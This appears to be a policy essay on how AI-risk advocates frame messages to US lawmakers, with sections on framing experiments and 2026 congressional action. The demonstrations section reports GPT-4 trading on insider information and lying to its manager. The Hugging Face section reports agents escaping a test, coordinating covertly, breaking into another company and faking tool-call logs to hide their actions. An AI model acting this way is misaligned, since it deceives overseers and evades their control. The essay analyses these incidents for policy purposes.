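Horizon replied that it is nonpartisan and that the offices direct the fellows' work. Scientific societies have also paid for experts to work in Congress since 1973. Without a fellow, an office that can't afford an AI specialist might rely on lobbyists.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a donor can influence policy without giving instructions. If a programme mostly attracts people who worry about extinction, its fellows will notice different emails and recommend different witnesses than a labour economist or a civil rights lawyer would. Researchers could test whether this happened by comparing the bills and witnesses of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that applied for one and did not get one. Offices can also reduce the problem by disclosing who pays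 a fellow and by taking fellows from programmes with different donors.

Dario Amodei's proposal for evaluators has revived the dispute. METR, the nonprofit he gave as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy has partly funded it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and proposed the if-then commitments, now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

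Hot Air goes further, claiming that Anthropic and its circle directly control the institutions that would carry out the evaluations. A grant or a marriage does not prove control. Amodei's terms let evaluators publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial approval. Under these terms, the company may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unflattering. He also wants government agencies to do the mandatory testing or license the organisations that do it.

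An evaluator that expects $200 million a year from one client has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Governments could remove that reason by collecting the fees from all frontier companies and choosing each company's evaluator themselves. Officials who believe Amodei's warnings and officials who think they are a sales pitch could both support this, because neither group would have to take his word for what the evaluators find.

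## Extinction, security or present harm: choosing the message

Officials can vote for independent evaluators for very different reasons, and those reasons will affect which laws they want next year. One official might support testing because China might steal American models, and another because nobody knows how to control superintelligence.

### What each frame gives an official reason to do

Officials tend to look for measures that fit the problem as they heard it, so the framing affects which laws they consider.

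| What the message puts first | What an official might do about it | What else it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Ban or pause superintelligence, preferably by treaty | Doing nothing, if the claim sounds absurd or the problem hopeless |
| Loss of control | Require tests and a reliable way to shut systems down | Helping a "careful" company get there first |
| National security | Restrict chip exports, protect models from theft, test for weapons knowledge | Building more powerful systems faster, especially for the military |
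| Economic competition | Pay for research, electricity supply and training | Cancelling rules that slow companies down |
| Harms already occurring | Protect children, workers and people who live near data centres | Leaving frontier models alone |

The table is based on reasoning about the content of the messages, not on empirical findings. Schiff and Schiff's experiment compared emails about competition with emails about ethics, but it did not track which bills the legislators went on to support. The last row is probably the easiest to check against experience. A legislator who worries about children using chatbots can pass an age limit and earn parents' thanks, but the limit won't affect a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

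### When security means going faster

Policymakers in Washington already accept that AI matters for national security, so the security frame needs the least explaining there. But it is just as useful to opponents of regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not become law. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President Vance warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and propaganda, as an advocate of regulation might, but he also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

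The AI Now Institute describes the same logic in other policy areas, where people cite the race with China to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to seek public money for large-scale AI.

Abiri thinks the argument fails even if security is all that matters. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules gives up lasting protection for a lead that may not last a year. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself could reply that even a three-month lead might be decisive. That reply is worth taking seriously, because the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* thought automated AI research could be close, although they drew the opposite conclusion from that possibility.

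Concern for national security can also lead to restraint, if an official thinks that the winner of the race might lose control of what it builds. Say that she values a decisive American lead at 100, a level position at 0 and loss of control at −1,000. If China stops and America carries on, the expected value to her is

100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p,

where p is the chance of losing control. The result is positive as long as p is below about 9 percent. If she puts p at 2 percent, she will want to race even against a rival that has stopped. At 15 percent she would rather both countries stopped, though she may still refuse to stop alone.

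*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that governments are moving towards the higher figure, citing the experts' warnings and the safety institutes that several countries have set up. But a government can easily open an institute and keep racing. The example does show that an advocate who uses the security frame should include loss of control, because a message only about China's progress leaves p at zero, and then racing always looks better.

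Voters want America to lead in AI, but they seem less attached to the race than many politicians assume. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's talk of a race for dominance, and only 22 percent of the Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center (2026) said that leading the world in AI was not too important or not at all important. But in an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter regulation even when told that America might lose its lead as a result (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A poll for a coalition of artists' groups, which is in a dispute with AI companies over copyright, also found guardrails more popular than leading China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey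 finds*).

The word "security" may not help much even with Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June online poll of 1,007 likely voters. Mandatory safety testing before release had 72 percent support among both Republicans and Democrats, while national-security testing by the federal government had 65 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among Democrats. The two questions differed in other ways too, so the word "security" may not explain the whole difference. Republicans did favour export controls on AI more than Democrats, by 72 to 61 percent. The poll covered only voters, and a senator on the Armed Services Committee may react quite differently.

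### Do extinction stories push out present harms?

Critics of the extinction frame often say it distracts people from what AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

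Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI's existential risk distract people from its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

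Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines slightly increased people's ratings of AI's capacity to do harm now. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no drop. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

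This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that a person who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about bias or jobs. But committee time is limited, even if people can worry about several risks at once. If a committee holds eight hearings on AI in a year and gives three to superintelligence, it has five left for everything else, however concerned its members are. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

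Some critics blame the extinction warnings for hype and investment in AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may in turn have led to the warnings. Counting hearings, bills and grants on each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023 would test the warnings' effects better than another survey of the public.

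### Fear, and something to do about it

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades and still disagree about how well they work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents say these messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases, while supporters point to changes in attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

According to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a large meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were particularly effective under certain circumstances. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found that they work only if people believe they can avert the threat, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. Frightening messages seem to work better when they recommend a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommend a habit. But they can also misfire, as when Nyhan and colleagues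 used pictures of sick children to promote vaccination and more people came to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

Most of this evidence is about what people think and intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals had generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured what people did, and it found that people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a calmer one.

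All of these studies were about members of the public and their own health. A voter who hears that AI could kill everyone has no protection comparable to a vaccine, and may reasonably prefer to think about something else. A legislator can vote for a bill, so the same warning might motivate a legislator more if the bill seems likely to help. If Witte and Allen's condition applies to officials, the defeatist parliamentarians García Martínez met would need an example of a government controlling a dangerous technology before more detail about the danger would have much effect. A vote is also a single act, like a vaccination, whereas supervising a testing agency for ten years takes repeated effort, like a diet.

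Climate researchers have compared messages on a much larger scale. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control group. They then measured four outcomes, and a different intervention did best on each of the first three:

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over the control group |
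|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer in time and place | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information online | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Pages of a tedious task, each of which paid for a tree | None | None |

The three interventions at the top of the table reduced tree planting, possibly in part because they took longer and left people with less patience for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, they found that five other interventions increased planting, including telling people about the scientific consensus.

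These were also ordinary members of the public, and their average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100. Still, frightening people was by far the best way to get them to share something, but it did not help get them to do any work. How far a message spreads may therefore be a poor measure of its effect, since a video about AI may get two million views without prompting anyone to call a legislator.

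### Tests of messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that advocates who want a public movement should stop leading with extinction. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant picked the most and least compelling message in each of 15 sets of four. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest participants, and those about extinction ranked last.

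The test ranked messages but did not measure whether any of them changed people's minds. For example, the 60 percent of people who like a message about jobs best might all have wanted regulation already, while another 5 percent might prefer a message about extinction and want regulation only after reading it. The jobs message would rank first, but all the new support would come from the extinction message. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who feared for their jobs rarely connected this fear to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on worried workers demanding laws.

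A much blunter message did well at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

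The change was smaller than that suggests. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the participants did not change their answer. Those new to the subject moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it.

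The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. People who choose to attend an evening talk with that title aren't typical. Their median answer before the talk was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison, and the unconvinced may have been less likely to fill in a second survey.

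The results from Harvard don't contradict the ranking, because an hour of argument is very different from a single sentence. A briefing is more like the talk, and the people in it are often newcomers too, though they haven't bought the book. So advocates could reasonably use jobs and children in an advertisement and explain loss of control in a meeting, but nobody has properly compared how officials respond to the two messages.

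The order of the argument may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August that responded to scripts about AI. The scripts began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to catastrophe, and ended with specific measures. In July, the section on catastrophe relied on warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and participants no longer dismissed the danger as scaremongering. Other parts of the script also changed, and focus groups are small, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

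Participants in the July groups supported the proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives responded more favourably to specific measures, such as a "kill switch", than to "more regulation". Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Companies can test messages as well. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found, in an experiment on 2,142 Americans, that a positive message about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. But the Engagious groups did not believe many of the optimistic claims they heard about AI transforming health, food and the economy.

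### Ask for what would work or for what can pass

ControlAI and MIRI want advocates to state the extinction risk plainly and ask for something that would prevent it. Their best argument is that officials can't choose the right remedy for a danger nobody has described to them. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a law on incident reports may change very little. An advocate who talks about jobs while worrying about extinction will get laws about jobs, and may look dishonest when officials learn what the real worry is. Officials have also responded to blunt warnings better than many people expected. Few of the congressional staffers Orpheus met found extinction far-fetched, and ControlAI says about half of the parliamentarians it briefed signed its statement.

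The usual reply is that signing a statement is much easier than imposing a ban, and the British statement didn't ask for one. Voters also seem to prefer rules to bans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, they chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent, even though the ban would have lasted only until research proved such systems safe. When the only alternative was no regulation, they chose the ban by 63 to 17 percent.

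Supporters of a ban can quote the same poll, in which 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The most likely explanation is that voters like this condition but would rather enforce it through standards than a ban. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the forced-choice questions are probably a better guide.

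Other advocates would build trust through modest measures and evidence. A modest law that passes does more good than a ban that fails, and officials who have worked with an advocate on a small bill may later listen to a larger warning. A testing agency's findings can also persuade people who would never believe a campaigner. The focus groups suggest that this approach doesn't require anyone to accept the argument about catastrophe first.

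Advocates of a blunt message can answer that there may not be time for a second bill. A small law also lets legislators tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and it could become the reason for refusing anything stronger.

Part of the disagreement is about numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a ban has a 2 percent chance of passing and would halve the risk of extinction, while a testing law has a 40 percent chance and would reduce the risk by a fiftieth. On average, a campaign for the ban would remove 1 percent of the risk and a campaign for the testing law 0.8 percent. If the testing law would instead reduce the risk by a tenth, its campaign would remove 4 percent. If the law would do almost nothing itself, but its findings would later give a ban a 5 percent chance that it wouldn't otherwise have had, its campaign would remove about 1 percent, the same as the campaign for the ban. People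 who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about strategy, because they have different guesses about how much small laws achieve and whether they lead to bigger ones.

Advocates can also pair a warning about extinction with a modest request. For example, they can tell a senator that AI might kill everyone and then request $15 million for a testing laboratory. This avoids hiding the real concern and gives the senator something she can do this year. She may wonder why a threat to all human life needs only $15 million, so the advocate should have an answer ready, such as that the laboratory would show whether stronger measures are necessary.

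### Do radicals help moderates?

The two camps also affect each other. A demand for a ban might make a testing law look reasonable, or it might make everyone who worries about AI look like a fanatic. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Some studies of real movements find that radicals help moderates, and others find no effect. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a group may turn radical when moderates are already winning.

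*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate group whose description was always the same. In the experiment on animal rights, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. Its methods also varied, from peaceful marches to blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood.

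Radical methods helped the moderates slightly. In the second experiment, on climate change, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 when the other group used radical methods and 69.3 when it did not, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. But in the animal rights experiment, radical methods reduced support for the group that used them by nearly one point, about four times what the moderates gained.

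Radical aims did not reliably change support for the moderates in that experiment, although participants identified with the moderates somewhat more. This is the result that matters for AI, because ControlAI and MIRI combine a very ambitious aim with briefings, books and letters to legislators. If it carries over, their demand for a ban neither helps nor harms people who ask for testing. A group with radical aims received much less support itself, averaging 2.53 compared with 4.46 for a group with moderate aims.

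Members of the public took part in these experiments too, and they read about one group straight after the other. Simpson and colleagues say this may have made a favourable contrast more likely. Nobody in the experiments was trying to link the two groups, but in Congress a lobbyist can tell a senator that the testing law is the first step towards a ban, and can quote ControlAI in support. Advocates of testing might do best to raise the subject themselves, saying whether they want a ban and what test results would lead them to support one.

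## Demonstrations and real incidents

An advocate who talks about losing control of AI is asking officials to imagine something they have never seen. A demonstration lets them watch a small version of it in a meeting room, and an accident puts it in the news without an advocate's help. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. Members of Congress proposed new laws within days but had passed none of them by early December.

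### Problem, remedy and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in the late 1970s to find out why some issues get the US federal government's attention and others don't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three mostly separate processes. Officials come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists work out remedies, often years before anybody wants one. Politics changes through elections, new administrations and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is a short period when all three favour action and someone who has been waiting with a proposal can get it adopted. The window closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough.

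A hypothetical example shows how much it could help to have a bill ready. Suppose that in any month there is a 20 percent chance that officials see AI as a pressing problem, a 30 percent chance that a workable bill exists and a 10 percent chance that the politics are favourable. If the three are independent, they coincide in 0.6 percent of months, or about once in 14 years. If advocates make sure that a workable bill always exists, the figure rises to 2 percent, or about once in four years. In reality the three aren't independent, because a disaster can change the politics overnight. But advocates can do more about the bill than about the other two, and Orpheus didn't have one when staffers asked for draft legislation in 2023.

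In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the sudden harms that make officials notice a problem. He compared the response to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event did more to advance an issue when an organised group was ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had long campaigned for better earthquake preparation, so after an earthquake struck, Congress heard about preparing for the next one. No comparable group campaigned about hurricanes, and the discussion after them was mostly about relief.

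The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing about oil spills for more than a decade, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill and let the states keep their stricter rules. Much of the remedy already existed, but the spill made it harder for legislators to leave the argument unsettled.

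Birkland's definition of a focusing event also requires that the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. Demonstrations usually fail this condition. A legislator can watch a frightening demonstration and get no questions about it from voters, because they haven't heard of it.

### What officials saw

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, presented a simulation at the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 in which GPT-4 worked as a stock trader for an invented company. The system received a tip about a coming merger, along with a reminder that trading on such tips was not allowed. It made the trade anyway and hid the reason when its manager asked, although nobody had told it to lie. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, told the BBC that his team had needed to search a little for a situation in which the system behaved this way.

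The demonstration can't have produced the summit's best-known results. Governments had already negotiated the declaration on AI risks, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a British AI safety institute the week before the summit. The demonstration may still have helped some officials understand what researchers mean by deception, which is hard to explain in the abstract.

At an April 2026 briefing on AI models without working safeguards, members of the US House Homeland Security Committee saw ways that someone could use such a model to help carry out a school shooting or a bombing (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, called it "very scary" and was struck by how little typing it had taken. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said most of what they saw was easy to get hold of and that Congress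 was "light years behind".

These are strong reactions from members of a party whose leaders mostly opposed new rules. But the demonstration was about people misusing AI, and Pfluger asked for guardrails to "keep kids safe". A legislator could fully grant that request without addressing systems that escape their developers' control. Neither man signed the September letter in which ten House members asked for urgent legislation, and neither was a founding member of an AI safety caucus in November. They may have pushed for rules in other ways, but their comments as they left the room are weak evidence that the briefing changed what they did.

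Other legislators were already worried that month without having seen a demonstration. At a House roundtable on 16 April, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's website. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat from Florida, said he had no faith that Congress would act in time. Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, replied that he did not think AI would kill people, but that the government should "seriously fund AI safety research".

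### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and work together on code. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent review on 26 August. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

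The agents also looked for ways to change or hide the record of what they had done. Some faked tool calls, the logged steps in which an agent uses other software. The reviewers found successful fakes in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though they described the faking as small-scale. The House members wrote in their letter that OpenAI was unaware of the hack for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had left testing environments and got into other organisations' systems.

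OpenAI was running an evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. A sceptic can therefore say that the agents did roughly what they were prompted to do but attacked the wrong target, and that the fault lay in a badly sealed test. That is partly right, but the incident still bears on Russell's argument about loss of control. His argument requires only that an AI system pursues an objective in ways its developers didn't intend and can't stop, not that it rebels. The agents at least acted in ways OpenAI didn't intend. The incident is much weaker evidence that developers can't stop such a system, because OpenAI noticed late and nobody has reported that it tried to switch the agents off and failed.

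The break-in met most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. Unlike an oil spill, it had no visible victims, since most voters had never heard of Hugging Face.

Some of the remedies predated OpenAI's disclosure of the incident. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards he said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was necessary, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, Warner quickly attached an existing remedy to a new problem.

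The same was true of the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that the two had released on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package got through the Science Committee in July, but the House had not voted on any by mid-September.

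### Lieu gets his specific harm

Ted Lieu was alarmed by frontier AI in 2023, but a year later he wanted to know what specific harm a law was supposed to stop. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu described as a response to a model that had "gone rogue".

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Ignoring an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day.

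The bill would probably not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (deliberate attempts to find a system's faults), and the break-in began in such a test. A company that provides a system to others would also need to have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which a new model is very unlikely to have earned.

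A shutdown order might not have helped anyway. If OpenAI didn't know about the attack for a week, the department couldn't have known either, so it couldn't have ordered the company to stop it. Monitoring and outside audits, as in the FRONTIER Act, fit this incident better. Lieu could reply that his bill is meant for larger emergencies and that its sponsors can still fix the exclusions. But the gap supports the fear that legislators in a hurry will write laws that don't address the problem.

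Lieu's history is consistent with Kingdon's account. He had signed a statement on extinction risk before he asked for a specific harm, so he was probably already worried before July and then had an event he could describe to colleagues in one sentence. His position in the party also improved when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. He said he wanted the bill passed before the old Congress ended.

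Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, criticised Congress's habit of waiting for proof of harm, which he said it had already shown with social media. Lieu's question in 2024 was reasonable for most laws, because a legislator who can't name the harm can't tell whether a bill would prevent it. But it works badly for a danger whose first clear example might be a catastrophe. The break-in gave Congress an example that did little damage, and the next one may do more.

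### Four days left in session

The September warnings came shortly before Congress was due to break for the election. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI. But on 11 September the House had only four session days left before the election, as Solender reported, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use the time for a narrow bill on data centres.

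Members of Congress also disagreed about what they wanted. A bipartisan group on the Senate Commerce Committee was negotiating a bill that OpenAI supported. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they thought the bill might let the industry police itself.

Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology. The next day President Trump posted that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes both men. Trump also called the fears a "hoax". He argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could benefit China.

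Breaking into a computer system is already a crime, which gives Trump's point about existing authority some support. But American hacking law mostly covers people who intend to get in without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The law also does little to make companies monitor their own tests. Johnson is right that legislators know less than engineers about frontier models. The same is true of aircraft, which legislators regulate by setting requirements and paying specialists to check that they are met.

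On 15 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to the leaders of both parties asking for immediate legislation on oversight, security and transparency. They called the break-ins "warning shots" and said Congress might not get another. The next day, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Johnson instead cancelled Thursday's votes, so the recess started a day early.

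Geoffrey Hinton spoke to members of Congress at the Capitol that same Wednesday, 16 September. Sanders had organised the closed briefing and invited senators from both parties. According to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026), the other speakers Sanders announced were Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the break-in. Cotra was a good choice because she could tell senators what the agents had done as well as what she feared.

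When asked how long lawmakers had, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit, citing NBC News. He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". The comparison is useful if it means an accident that reveals careless practices. But Chernobyl killed people and spread radiation across Europe, so a listener who looks up what happened at Hugging Face may feel misled.

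That morning, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. If Hinton is right about the year, about three and a half months of it will have passed before the new members can vote.

Later in September Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits, but allows for future regulation. The companies' commitments go further than their earlier ones but are not binding.

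### After the election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These majorities are large, but too small to pass a law that Trump vetoes, because an override takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

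The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November, gives a rough idea of how many might be interested. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists three co-chairs and 26 founding members, including Lieu. Eight of the 29, including Moran, are Republicans. A caucus is an informal group and can't send bills to the floor, but this one plans to bring in developers, experts and officials to brief members soon after any serious AI incident. If it does, an organised group will be ready to use the next break-in. Birkland found that having such a group was very important in the case of earthquakes.

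The FRONTIER Act ran into the same dispute that had delayed the oil spill law. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants to override only the weaker state laws, which Lieu also prefers. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him. That would make the bill stronger, but she would lose a Republican who could defend it to a president of his own party.

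Legislators found it easier to agree about electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits and protect customers from energy costs linked to data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill still faced amendments and a final vote. It deals with complaints voters had made in local ballots, but it would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI.

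Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar had introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in September. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation and the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already shown the first ability. Whether the bill would have applied to them depends on how its criteria combine, and opponents will surely ask whether it bans existing systems.

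### The scandal that moved the chip bills

The measures closest to becoming law in early December came from a different scandal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company was a large Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders then agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

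This case fits Kingdon's model. The three bills had been in preparation for months and changed little. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. In 2026 the remedy was still available, the scandal made the problem vivid, and Nvidia had lost support in both parties.

One of the bills would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. In 2023, Bourgon had asked senators for a registry of such chips so that governments could limit the development of superintelligence. Three years later, Congress was close to passing a related measure because it feared China. Advocates can get part of what they want from legislators who don't share their worry, but those legislators may lose interest once China no longer seems to be getting the chips.

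### Words, bills, inquiries, law and money

These responses differ in what they oblige anyone to do. The table shows where each stood on about 4 December.

| Response | What had happened | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Letters, speeches, a new caucus and the voluntary accord | Nothing |
| Bills | The Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, the superintelligence ban and others | Nothing until Congress passes them |
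| Inquiries | Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, and Democratic promises of more from January | Companies may have to produce documents and witnesses |
| Binding rules | No new federal law on the safety of frontier models, but a Commerce Department rule on Chinese access to restricted chips through overseas data centres | Companies covered by the chip rule must comply |
| Money | No reported federal appropriation in response to the break-in | Nothing |

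Inquiries may matter more than the table suggests, since from January Democratic committee chairs can summon witnesses and demand documents. But the chairs have limited attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what legislators have promised to investigate. Of its four latest entries on 1 December, one was about Google's dealings with schools, one about surveillance technology and two about Nvidia. Other Democrats planned to look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but this is likely to get less attention than a scandal involving a spy.

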